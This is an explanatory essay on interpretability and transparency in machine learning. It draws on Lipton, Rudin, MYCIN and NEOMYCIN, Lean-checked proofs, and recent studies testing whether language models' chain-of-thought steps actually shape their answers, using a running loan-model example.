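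Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, used records of 10,401 intensive care stays at a children's hospital to predict which of 128 diagnoses applied to each patient. They arranged 13 kinds of measurement, such as heart rate and blood glucose, hour by hour. They compared logistic regression with a recurrent network, which processes the hours in order and carries information forward from each hour to the next.

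| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 936 hourly values and markers for missing values | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 hand-made summaries | 0.847 |
| Recurrent network | Hourly values and markers for missing values | 0.873 |

The AUC here pools the predictions for all diagnoses, so a model using only how common each diagnosis was would score 0.713. The hand-made summaries closed just under half the gap between logistic regression and the network.

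Many of these summaries are easier to read than the argument suggests. A doctor would understand the highest heart rate in the last 12 hours, or the slope of a line through the blood pressure readings. Others are harder, such as the standard deviation of the marker for missing values, which is largest when a measurement is missing exactly half the time. The difference between the first and last readings is also hard to interpret because the model uses it alongside both readings, so a person has to combine three weights to learn how a rise in heart rate affects the prediction.

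However, using raw inputs meets only one of the three conditions for decomposability. The recurrent network has roughly 230,000 parameters, and the researchers don't explain what any of them mean. Its calculations pass through two layers of 128 memory cells, which nobody has explained either.

Even an input with a simple name can mean different things. A heart rate might be missing because the patient had gone for a walk or because there was an emergency. According to Lipton and colleagues, a recurrent network could use the other measurements to tell these cases apart, while a linear model has to treat every missing heart rate as if it were the same fixed reading. This flexibility may partly explain the network's greater accuracy, but it also means that the marker for a missing heart rate has no single effect a person could describe. Choosing the network therefore means giving up the proof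 about training for a model that has familiar inputs but is not decomposable.

The two forms conflict more directly when the lender wants training itself to produce a simple model. Dropping a feature is a yes-or-no choice, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that penalizing each feature the model uses makes the training problem non-convex and NP-hard.

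Scorecards with whole-number points have the same difficulty. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes scorecards whose points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The lender could try to make one by multiplying the loan model's weights by 4, to use the full range, and rounding the results. Late payments would get 3 points each and the debt ratio 10, but the weight on credit history would round from −0.4 to 0. The scorecard would leave out credit history, although 20 years of it lowers the log-odds of default by 2 in the original model.

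A direct search for the best whole numbers avoids this, but 20 features allow 21²⁰ combinations, about 3 × 10²⁶. Rudin reports that a specialized program can find the best scorecard, or nearly the best, within minutes when the number of features is moderate. The lender could then have readable points and evidence that they are close to optimal, but it would not know whether the search would finish without running it.

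### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her argument is mainly about structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning), where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a program learned from data on one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It wrongly predicts arrests, and fails to predict them, about as often as COMPAS does. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes because it uses fewer entries. If staff get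 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn. A 2018 competition run by FICO is better evidence for interpretable models. The organizers asked for a black-box model of credit default and an explanation of it. But according to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model she helped build won a prize.

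Rudin suggests that an accurate and readable model is likely to exist because a finite dataset usually fits many different models almost equally well. Many may come within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin presents it as a theory still to be confirmed. Having so many good models can also reduce algorithmic transparency, because a small change to the data or the training program may produce a completely different one, as with the greedy tree.

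*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining difference matters for some purposes. In the letter-recognition task from 2012, the best additive model made almost three times as many mistakes as a random forest.

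Lipton and Rudin agree that simple models depend on well-prepared features, but they differ on how much meaning the preparation destroys. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and the most accurate models used a few meaningful features. This gives a lender with a table of payments and debts good reason to try a readable model first. The case for doing so is weaker with hourly hospital records or photographs, where the raw values are not yet useful features.

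Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable models on a much larger scale, using 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tried nine methods on the numerical outcomes and seven on the others, with four methods in both groups. For each dataset, they used half the cases for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, and repeated this with four different divisions. They limited ordinary decision trees to six levels of questions to keep them readable.

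On numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines ranked first. The next group included *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, and linear models with added squares and products of the features. Ordinary linear regression was in the lowest group. On yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly, but the researchers found no stable order among the rest. A lender predicting default therefore has little reason to expect another readable model to beat logistic regression by much, and would have to test several to see whether one does.

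The benchmark included no unreadable models, so it can't show whether readable models are less accurate. It does show some tradeoffs in seeking both forms at once. Ordinary linear regression has a convex loss and one weight per feature, but it was among the least accurate methods for numerical outcomes. Adding squares and products improves accuracy and keeps the loss convex, but it turns 20 features into as many as 230 terms. Explainable boosting machines were more accurate still and use curves that people can read, but their training algorithm builds the curves in small greedy steps, without a comparable proof that they are the best ones.

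For trees, the method with the guarantee, which searches for an optimal tree, took roughly 100 times as long to train as the greedy method. Its trees were smaller, but the greedy trees were slightly more accurate on new cases.

### A second meaning for algorithmic transparency

Billa and colleagues sort their methods by Lipton's three levels, but they use a later definition of algorithmic transparency. Their examples of it are naive Bayes and *k-nearest neighbors* rather than linear regression. K-nearest neighbors finds the past cases most similar to a new one and predicts the most common outcome among them.

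Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand how a model gets from any input to its output. This description concerns the finished model, whereas the original definition concerned the algorithm that trained it.

They also nest the three levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. A decision tree loses levels as it grows. A person can work through a small tree as a whole, but has to take a larger one apart to understand it. A very large tree with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent, because people need mathematical tools to analyze it.

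The four models show how much depends on the definition.

| Model | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent, original sense? | Algorithmically transparent, later sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model with a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression on 500 anonymous columns, with a penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small greedy tree | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| Large neural network | Only in part | No | No |

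The greedy tree is an exception to the nesting under the original definition of algorithmic transparency, because a person can read every part of it without any assurance that training found the best tree. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. If the loan model's columns were named only A, B and C, a person could still work out a prediction by hand without knowing what any weight meant.

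The nesting makes more sense with the later definition. A person who understands every question in a tree, and how the branches connect, can follow any applicant from the first question to the prediction. How the program chose the questions no longer matters. The regression on 500 anonymous columns also fits, because analysts can follow its arithmetic even if they can't explain its parts. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid the problem with columns A, B and C by requiring readable inputs for simulatability as well.

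Neural networks are harder to classify. Every calculation in a trained network is on record, so an analyst with a computer could follow an input through to the output, just as with the 500 columns. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue for excluding networks because nobody can fully observe their loss surface and training finds only approximate solutions. But those are facts about training, which their definition leaves out. The same test would also exclude many of the trees they call transparent, because those trees are built greedily. A better reason to exclude networks might be that a person can summarize what a weighted sum does with its inputs but can't yet do that for a large network.

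Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, adopt the later meaning and also use k-nearest neighbors as their example. The basic method trains only by storing past cases, so the original definition has almost nothing to apply to.

Both meanings of algorithmic transparency are still in use. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) cites Lipton for a definition that combines them, covering the learning algorithm's inner workings and its "decision-making processes". *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires simulatability and decomposability, much as Lipton defined them, but not algorithmic transparency. If a supplier promised a lender an "algorithmically transparent" model, the lender might expect a proof about retraining but get a k-nearest neighbors model instead.

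The meaning of decomposability has changed less, but some writers use the term more narrowly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines it as the ability to write a model's output as a sum, or other combination, of contributions from its inputs. By that definition, the regression on 500 anonymous columns is decomposable, because each column contributes separately to the log-odds. The survey warns that the parts of a decomposable model can be difficult to interpret.

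### Transparency as disclosure

In policy and journalism, algorithmic transparency usually means disclosure. People who use, regulate or are affected by an algorithm should be able to find out that it is in use and which factors influence its decisions. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska used the phrase this way in a 2016 paper about news organizations, but the principle goes back to the automated credit scoring of the 1970s.

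Disclosure is independent of both original forms. If the lender kept its four weights secret, its analysts would still understand the model completely, but applicants would know nothing about it. A laboratory could publish all the code, data and weights of a large neural network without making the network's training predictable or its parts readable.

Rudin makes a similar distinction between models that are too complicated to understand and models that are secret. COMPAS seems to be only secret, since its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company released it. Disclosure can also affect how people use a prediction. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

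### Code, hardware and data

Even people with full access to a system can fail to understand it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy aside and divides this understanding into three kinds:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data.

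Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers have added patches to make their many sub-models work together. These patches have no scientific rationale, so the program may no longer follow the algorithm in its description.

Structural transparency matters because code can contain errors even when the algorithm is correct. When cosmologists ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, the results disagreed, and the comparison exposed coding errors that no one in the field had noticed.

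A program can also go wrong on just one run. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal that fault.

Lipton's two forms do not cover the code or the individual run. Suppose a clerk at the lender enters a debt ratio of 60%, and the program passes it to the loan model as 60 instead of 0.6. The debt ratio then adds 150 to the log-odds instead of 1.5, and the lender almost certainly refuses the applicant. Knowing that training found the single best weights would not reveal the mistake, and neither would reading those weights. Someone has to check the values that the program used for this applicant.

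Creel's division is coarser in another respect, because functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the model it produces. Creel acknowledges Lipton's separation of the two and encourages others to subdivide the category where that helps. The distinction matters for neural networks, because people know how the learning algorithm works but not how the trained network arrives at a classification.

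## Systems that reason in steps

Lipton's scheme covers only supervised learning. Other programs reach a conclusion in steps, and some of these programs have learned nothing from data. Applying the two ideas to them goes beyond Lipton's papers. Such a program is decomposable if a person can state what each step means and each step was part of how the program reached its answer. The closest equivalent to algorithmic transparency is understanding the procedure that chooses the steps well enough to predict its behavior, for example that it will always finish.

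### Rules and an inference engine

In its older sense, *machine reasoning* means drawing conclusions from knowledge that people have written down. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes its two main components. A *knowledge base* holds facts and relationships in symbols a computer can process, and a general-purpose *inference engine* combines them to reach conclusions. The same engine could apply a bank's rules about loans or a hospital's rules about infections.

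*Expert systems* were early programs of this kind. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN was trying to work out which organism was responsible, and three of its rules mattered. Slightly simplified, they are:

- *Rule 543.* If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or a third organism.
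- *Rule 395.* If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has not received corticosteroids.
- *Rule 343.* If the patient is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defenses against infection), then the patient is not immunosuppressed.

MYCIN worked backward from its goal. Rule 543 depended on whether the patient had received corticosteroids. Rule 395 could settle that, but it depended on whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Rule 343 could settle that, but it depended on whether the patient was a compromised host, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer. The doctor answered no. MYCIN then concluded from Rule 343 that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and from Rule 395 that the patient had not received corticosteroids, so Rule 543 did not apply.

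Before answering, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, and type it again to move one rule closer to the goal. After the consultation, the doctor could ask how MYCIN knew that the patient had not received steroids, and it would cite Rule 395. Čyras and colleagues call this a *trace explanation*. Unlike many post-hoc explanations, it lists the rules the program actually ran. A reader can also work out that if the doctor had answered "yes", the question about steroids would have stayed open under these rules, because Rules 343 and 395 both require a "no".

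The number 0.4 is harder to interpret. Clancey explains that such numbers, though they look like probabilities, generally combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering the organism when choosing a treatment. A dangerous organism could therefore get a higher number than a more common but milder one. Although MYCIN's rules were in plain language, some of its parameters had no single clear meaning.

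### Why readable rules did not reveal the strategy

Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The students needed to learn how to approach a diagnosis, but the rules contained much less about this than their readability suggested.

Some of MYCIN's strategy was recorded only in the order of a rule's conditions. When MYCIN tried Rule 543, it established that the patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial. Going from the general to the specific is sensible, but MYCIN couldn't explain that strategy.

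The order of the rules, on the other hand, had no medical basis. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which depended on when people had entered them. It therefore tried Rule 535, on alcoholism, before Rule 543, on steroids. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of the sequence a doctor had planned and which were accidental.

Conditions that looked alike also served different purposes. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader might mistake it for evidence about the organism.

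The rules also left out the reasons for believing them. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule included neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life, but MYCIN had no basis for such an exception. Clancey found that doctors, too, often couldn't explain why their own rules were correct, or could explain them only slowly and tentatively.

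MYCIN did fairly well by the extended definitions. Most of its rules had a plain meaning, and anyone who had them and understood the engine could predict the next question. I think the trouble was that the authors had used the missing knowledge to write the rules but had not recorded it, so no one could reliably recover it by reading the program's parts. When Clancey and colleagues later reorganized the rules, they needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the conditions were for.

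### Explaining the strategy

The reorganized system, NEOMYCIN, stored the strategy for making a diagnosis separately from the medical knowledge (Clancey and Letsinger, *NEOMYCIN*). Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) report in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* that the strategy consisted of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 *metarules* for carrying them out. None of them mentioned medicine. One metarule was to ask about any feature that would help characterize a recent finding, and the medical knowledge included the fact that severity is a feature of headaches. Together, this metarule and this fact led NEOMYCIN to ask a patient named Mary how severe her headache was.

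Typing WHY now produced a *strategic explanation*. The first gave NEOMYCIN's current aim, which was to characterize the information it had just obtained and develop its list of possible diagnoses. A second WHY gave the higher-level aim of considering recent findings thoroughly, and a third gave the aim above that, identifying the main problems. The user could also ask for an abstract version that did not mention headaches and would apply to any other finding.

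To produce these answers, the program recorded every task it started and every metarule it used, along with the hypothesis or finding involved. It then inserted those details into prepared phrases. The explanations therefore described the rules that had controlled the consultation, instead of being made up to fit the result.

This worked only for decisions that the metarules controlled. Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN could not properly explain actions hidden in ordinary program code, and they had to rewrite two basic functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks. NEOMYCIN also couldn't explain why its metarules came in a particular order or what justified them, the same problem MYCIN had with its rules. In trials, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy.

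Clancey later claimed less for justifications too. In the 1970s the researchers had treated the explanation behind a rule as objective evidence that the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey instead calls such explanations "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

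Čyras and colleagues warn that using symbols doesn't by itself make modern reasoning systems explainable. One of their examples is a program that reconfigures a telephone network to keep delays below 25 milliseconds. If it finds no solution, a list of every configuration it tried would probably not help an engineer much. A better explanation is a small set of requirements that cannot all be met, such as the limit on delay and a limit on the number of links in a route. The engineer can check that these conflict without following the search that found them.

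### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can separate the search from the result even more completely. To use a *proof checker* such as Lean, a person or program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

An even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). Since m + n is a whole number, the sum is also even. Lean would check each step of this proof, including the rule of arithmetic that lets us factor out the 2. The check would be the same whether a mathematician had thought of the proof or a program had found it after a million failed attempts.

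OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an AI-written proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

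About 10,000 AI agents worked on the successful attempt at once, and they found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at normal speed without a break. Another model then spent 17 hours producing and verifying a version of the proof in Lean.

Nobody has to read those messages to know that the theorem is true. The agents may have followed thousands of bad ideas, but that doesn't affect whether the steps of the finished proof are valid. A user can run the checker again without trusting the agents or the company.

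The user does have to know what the theorem is. The official prize problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements, which Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* writes out separately in Lean. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist, and under C and D, they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. Someone who heard only that "Navier–Stokes has been solved" might wrongly assume that the theorem covers a fluid with no outside force.

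Definitions matter just as much. OpenAI explains that the difficulty was making the breakdown come from the motion of the fluid and not from an infinite force put in by hand. If a Lean definition of "force" accidentally allowed infinite forces, a theorem about breakdown could become easy and uninteresting, and Lean would still accept a valid proof of it. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one its users intended. A reader of another post there, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), considers this a more likely source of error than bugs in Lean, but presumes that people have checked the Navier–Stokes statement carefully. Such a check takes expertise, but the expert can focus on the statement and its definitions and leave the proof to the computer.

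Checking a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Every line has an exact meaning, but a reader may not be able to tell which few lines contain the main idea and which are bookkeeping. OpenAI also published a written proof and described the central object as a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. That description helps a person understand the result in a way that a successful check in Lean does not. According to Computational Complexity, most of the AI-written papers in a later OpenAI release were hard to read even for experts. Henry Yuen, who had worked on one of the problems OpenAI's system solved, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof is presumably correct, since it has a Lean version, but will take time to digest. Yuen found the accompanying document about the system's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

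A user also can't tell from the proof whether the same agents could solve the next problem. OpenAI had tried them on all the open Millennium problems, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after they had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. People can predict how the checker will treat a proof, but they had no guarantee the search would find one.

### Do a language model's written steps matter?

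Language models often write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. A model reviewing the refused loan applicant might write that two late payments are a warning sign, that a debt ratio of 0.6 is high, and that the lender should therefore refuse. Each sentence is easy to understand, but the model might have recommended refusal even if it had never written the one about late payments. In the lender's formula, by contrast, the late payments added 1.6 to the score.

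The written steps can affect the answer, because a language model uses its own earlier words as input when it produces new ones. The model can also work out part or all of an answer in its internal activations, without relying on what it has written. To find out which happened, researchers alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this by cutting chains short. They split each chain into sentences and, after each one, ended the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and confidence. The sentence that produced the largest rise in confidence marked the point where the answer settled.

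Suppose a chain has 20 sentences. If the model has to answer after the eighth, its confidence is 0.25. After the ninth it is 0.90, and it stays near there for the remaining eleven, so the answer settled at the ninth sentence.

Researchers tested three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, often settled on its answer after only 13–23% of its reasoning chain, depending on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settled after 43–68%. The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

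The researchers then corrupted some of gpt-oss-20b's chains on problems from a mathematics competition. They changed a random 20% of the numbers by between 1 and 5. When they did this to the part before the settling point and made the model answer from that part alone, it kept its original answer 61% of the time. When they changed only the numbers after that part, it kept its answer 95% of the time. With half the numbers changed, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

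These results show that the early steps usually matter more, but the later ones still have some effect, since changing half their numbers altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is also biased toward making the later steps look unimportant, because the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to its answer.

Many of the later sentences looked like the model double-checking itself. Scalena and colleagues think these had little or no influence on the answer. That is probably true of most of them, but a real check of a correct answer would also leave it unchanged. We can't distinguish a check that found no mistake from text that only resembles one by cutting the chain short.

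The 13–68% range may also be too high for chains in general, because the researchers used only problems where reasoning clearly helped. They dropped every problem the model could answer correctly without a chain and kept only those where the chain substantially raised its confidence in the correct answer. On easier problems, a model may have its answer before it writes anything.

### Changing the text or changing the activations

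Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, asked a more specific question, which is whether the content of a particular step reaches the answer. They wrote puzzles with invented words, so that models couldn't know the answers from training. A puzzle might include these facts:

- The teacher of Grun is Velto.
- The city of Velto is Parsil.
- The city of Mabo is Torvin.

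The question is which city Grun's teacher comes from. The model writes "Velto" as its first step and then answers "Parsil". If the first step had been "Mabo", the answer should have been "Torvin". The actual puzzles took two to six steps.

The usual test is to edit the text. The researchers replaced "Velto" with "Mabo" in the model's written step and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, then produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time.

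But a model that reads "Mabo" in its own notes may follow the edit even if it would normally have reached the answer some other way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore also changed the activations without changing the text. They ran the model on a version of the puzzle whose first step really was "Mabo", saved the activations at that word, and inserted them at "Velto" in the original run. If the answer changed to "Torvin", the answer depended on the content of that step.

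This happened for 76.9% of the steps. Inserting the same activations at a random place produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, so the effect was not just general disruption. Changing the activations for the relevant fact in the puzzle itself worked 83% of the time, roughly the most the method could be expected to detect.

The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 percentage points for two-step puzzles and 7 for six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text editing as upper limits. But scores from the activation test may be too low, because they inserted the new activations partway through the network, after its earlier layers had processed the original word. The true share could lie between the two figures.

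In a weaker model with 1.7 billion parameters, the steps carried their content into the answer 68.4% of the time in two-step puzzles but only 29.7% in six-step ones, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers counted only runs in which the model got the right answer in the right format. So on long puzzles, the weaker model often wrote correct steps and reached the correct answer, but the answer didn't depend on those steps in the way the text suggested. The comparison involves only two models from one family, so it doesn't show that larger models are always more faithful to their written reasoning.

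### Why the studies seem to disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of why three quarters of the steps mattered in one study, while in the other a model could stop after a fifth of its chain. In the invented-word puzzles, each step supplies a name that the next step needs, and the required format leaves no room for repetition. When a model works on a mathematics problem, it may reach the answer, restate it and check it twice, so most of the text can be unnecessary even if most of the steps leading to the answer matter.

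The results also depend on how researchers interfere with a chain. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 larger models.

| Study | Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Mathematics, logic and science | End the chain early | Answer settled after 13–23% of the chain in one model and 43–68% in another |
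| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Invented-word puzzles | Edit one step's text | Predicted answer 88.2% of the time |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Invented-word puzzles | Replace one step's activations | Predicted answer 76.9% of the time |
| Basu and Chakraborty | School mathematics | Delete one sentence | Answer changed for 1% to 93% of sentences, depending on the model |

The 1% comes from Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of the problems with a chain of thought and only 2% without one. The model needed the chain, but could manage without any single sentence of it, perhaps because the other sentences contained the same information. Deleting a sentence tests whether the rest of the chain can replace it. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's medical examples, the eleventh step names the diagnosis, so a model that loses the third step can still read the conclusion.

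How much a model's answer depends on any single sentence of its reasoning can vary by task. When Claude Opus judged film reviews that were clearly positive or negative, deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 3% of the time. The figure rose to 35% for reviews that mixed praise and criticism, and two other models showed smaller increases. Losing one sentence matters little when they all support the same conclusion, but it can change the answer when they conflict.

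Basu and Chakraborty attribute much of the difference between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, because o4-mini and two DeepSeek models trained that way depended heavily on individual steps in mathematics. The evidence is suggestive but partly circular, because they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in their tests. Its developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained. Nemotron-Ultra, which they also classified as lacking this training, depended on individual steps in mathematics about as much as o4-mini did.

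A readable sentence in a chain of thought may contribute to the computation, be interchangeable with other steps, or have no effect. Even when a step matters, the text doesn't show how the network used it. Methods that decompose a network's weights address that question.

The wording doesn't reliably show which sentences matter, but the activations contain some clues. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations to recognize when a model had settled on its answer. Ending the chain at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The classifier could also show a reader where the answer settled, though not reliably in every model. On one set of mathematics problems, it missed the settling point in a quarter of Gemma's chains.

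## Which form serves which person

In the 2015 KDnuggets post, Lipton remarked that demands for interpretability mostly come from outside machine learning, and that the people who make them usually want to understand the model, not the algorithm that trained it. He was speaking from experience and gave no data, but the remark fits the lender's case fairly well. A refused applicant asks about the late payments, and hardly ever about whether the training algorithm converged. But people outside machine learning have very different jobs, and some of them need to know about training.

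### Roles around a model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They define six roles, and one person can hold several.

| Role | What the person does | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | The lender's developers or an outside supplier |
| Operator | Enters the inputs and receives the outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
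| Executor | Makes the decision that the output informs | Senior staff who set the rule for refusals |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | The applicant |
| Data-subject | Appears in the training data | Earlier applicants |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | A financial regulator or ombudsman |

The employee who tells an applicant "no" is only an operator here, because senior staff decided beforehand to refuse anyone above 50%. The executor is harder to identify when a system recommends a medical treatment, because the doctor decides what to advise and the patient decides whether to accept. Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated which of the two it is.

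They use "transparency" for information about a system's inner workings and training data, and "explanation" for post-hoc accounts of its outputs. Their "transparency" covers parts of both of Lipton's forms. In their view, creators and examiners need both transparency and explanations. Operators, executors and decision-subjects mainly need explanations, though transparency may also matter to decision-subjects in some situations. Data-subjects never see an output, so only transparency helps them.

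Among outsiders, data-subjects have the best reason to ask about training. If an earlier borrower asks the lender to delete their file, the deletion takes effect at once in a k-nearest neighbors model, which predicts directly from stored cases. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a neural network's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. The same is true of the loan model, but with an L2 penalty, retraining has a single solution, so the lender can work out exactly what removing the file changed. If the weights also depended on a random start, the lender couldn't as easily separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the new start.

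*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) matches the same six roles to four kinds of question from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science.

- *What* does the system do? Operators ask this. A bank teller has to know the format for a date of birth and which output to pass on.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer is a pattern in the world that the system has picked up. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects ask this, for example when an examiner wants to know whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk.
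- *How* does it get from input to output? Creators ask this, because they have to change the system when it goes wrong.
- *Where* does the processing happen? This mostly concerns creators who choose hardware, but a customer may want to know which country holds their data.

All four questions concern the finished system, and Zednik warns against confusing the program that turns inputs into outputs with the learning algorithm. Decomposability helps with "how" and sometimes with "why". Algorithmic transparency has no obvious place in the scheme, although a creator can reasonably ask whether next month's training will succeed.

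Zednik also thinks applicants have a claim to know why but not how, because they own their data but the company owns the processing. In the loan model, it is hard to answer one question without answering the other. If the lender tells the applicant how much the two late payments mattered, anyone can divide by two to find the weight of each one.

### Knowledge and goals

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that a person's role is a poor guide to what they need. A doctor and a patient both use a diagnosis to make decisions, but they know different things and need different explanations. An auditor with little training in machine learning may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer. Needs can also change within a role as people get used to a model.

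They therefore describe what people know separately from what they want. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. For what people want, they list seven objectives, including improving a model, complying with rules, acting on an output and contesting a decision. They also list smaller tasks, each of which can serve several objectives. For example, finding discriminatory behavior helps an applicant contest a refusal and helps a bank decide whether to rely on the model.

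The refused applicant may know nothing about logistic regression and still be the only person who knows that one of the late payments was the bank's mistake. Suresh and colleagues also consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it leaves out the social background. One of their examples is redlining, the American practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods, often because Black people lived there. That history may have shaped the lender's files, but neither a proof of convergence nor a weight of 0.8 would show it.

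The objection is a good one for people who design explanations, but roles are still useful because they determine which decisions a person can make. An applicant who knows more statistics than everyone at the branch still can't change the 50% cutoff.

### Five people and one loan model

Suppose the lender now retrains its loan model every month with an L2 penalty, so that each month's files determine a single best set of weights.

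An *engineer* decides each month whether to put the new weights into service. One month the weight on the debt ratio drops from 2.5 to about 0.025. If training ran to the end, the engineer knows from the proof that a different random start can't be the cause, so the files or the settings must have changed. The engineer can guess the cause from the weight, which would shrink about a hundredfold if a data supplier had begun to record debts as percentages. If the engineer missed this and branch staff went on entering ratios, our applicant's debts would add 0.015 to the log-odds instead of 1.5, and the predicted probability of default would fall from 65% to 29%. Neither kind of understanding would reveal some problems, such as a change in the supplier's definition of default, which might shift all four weights by small and believable amounts.

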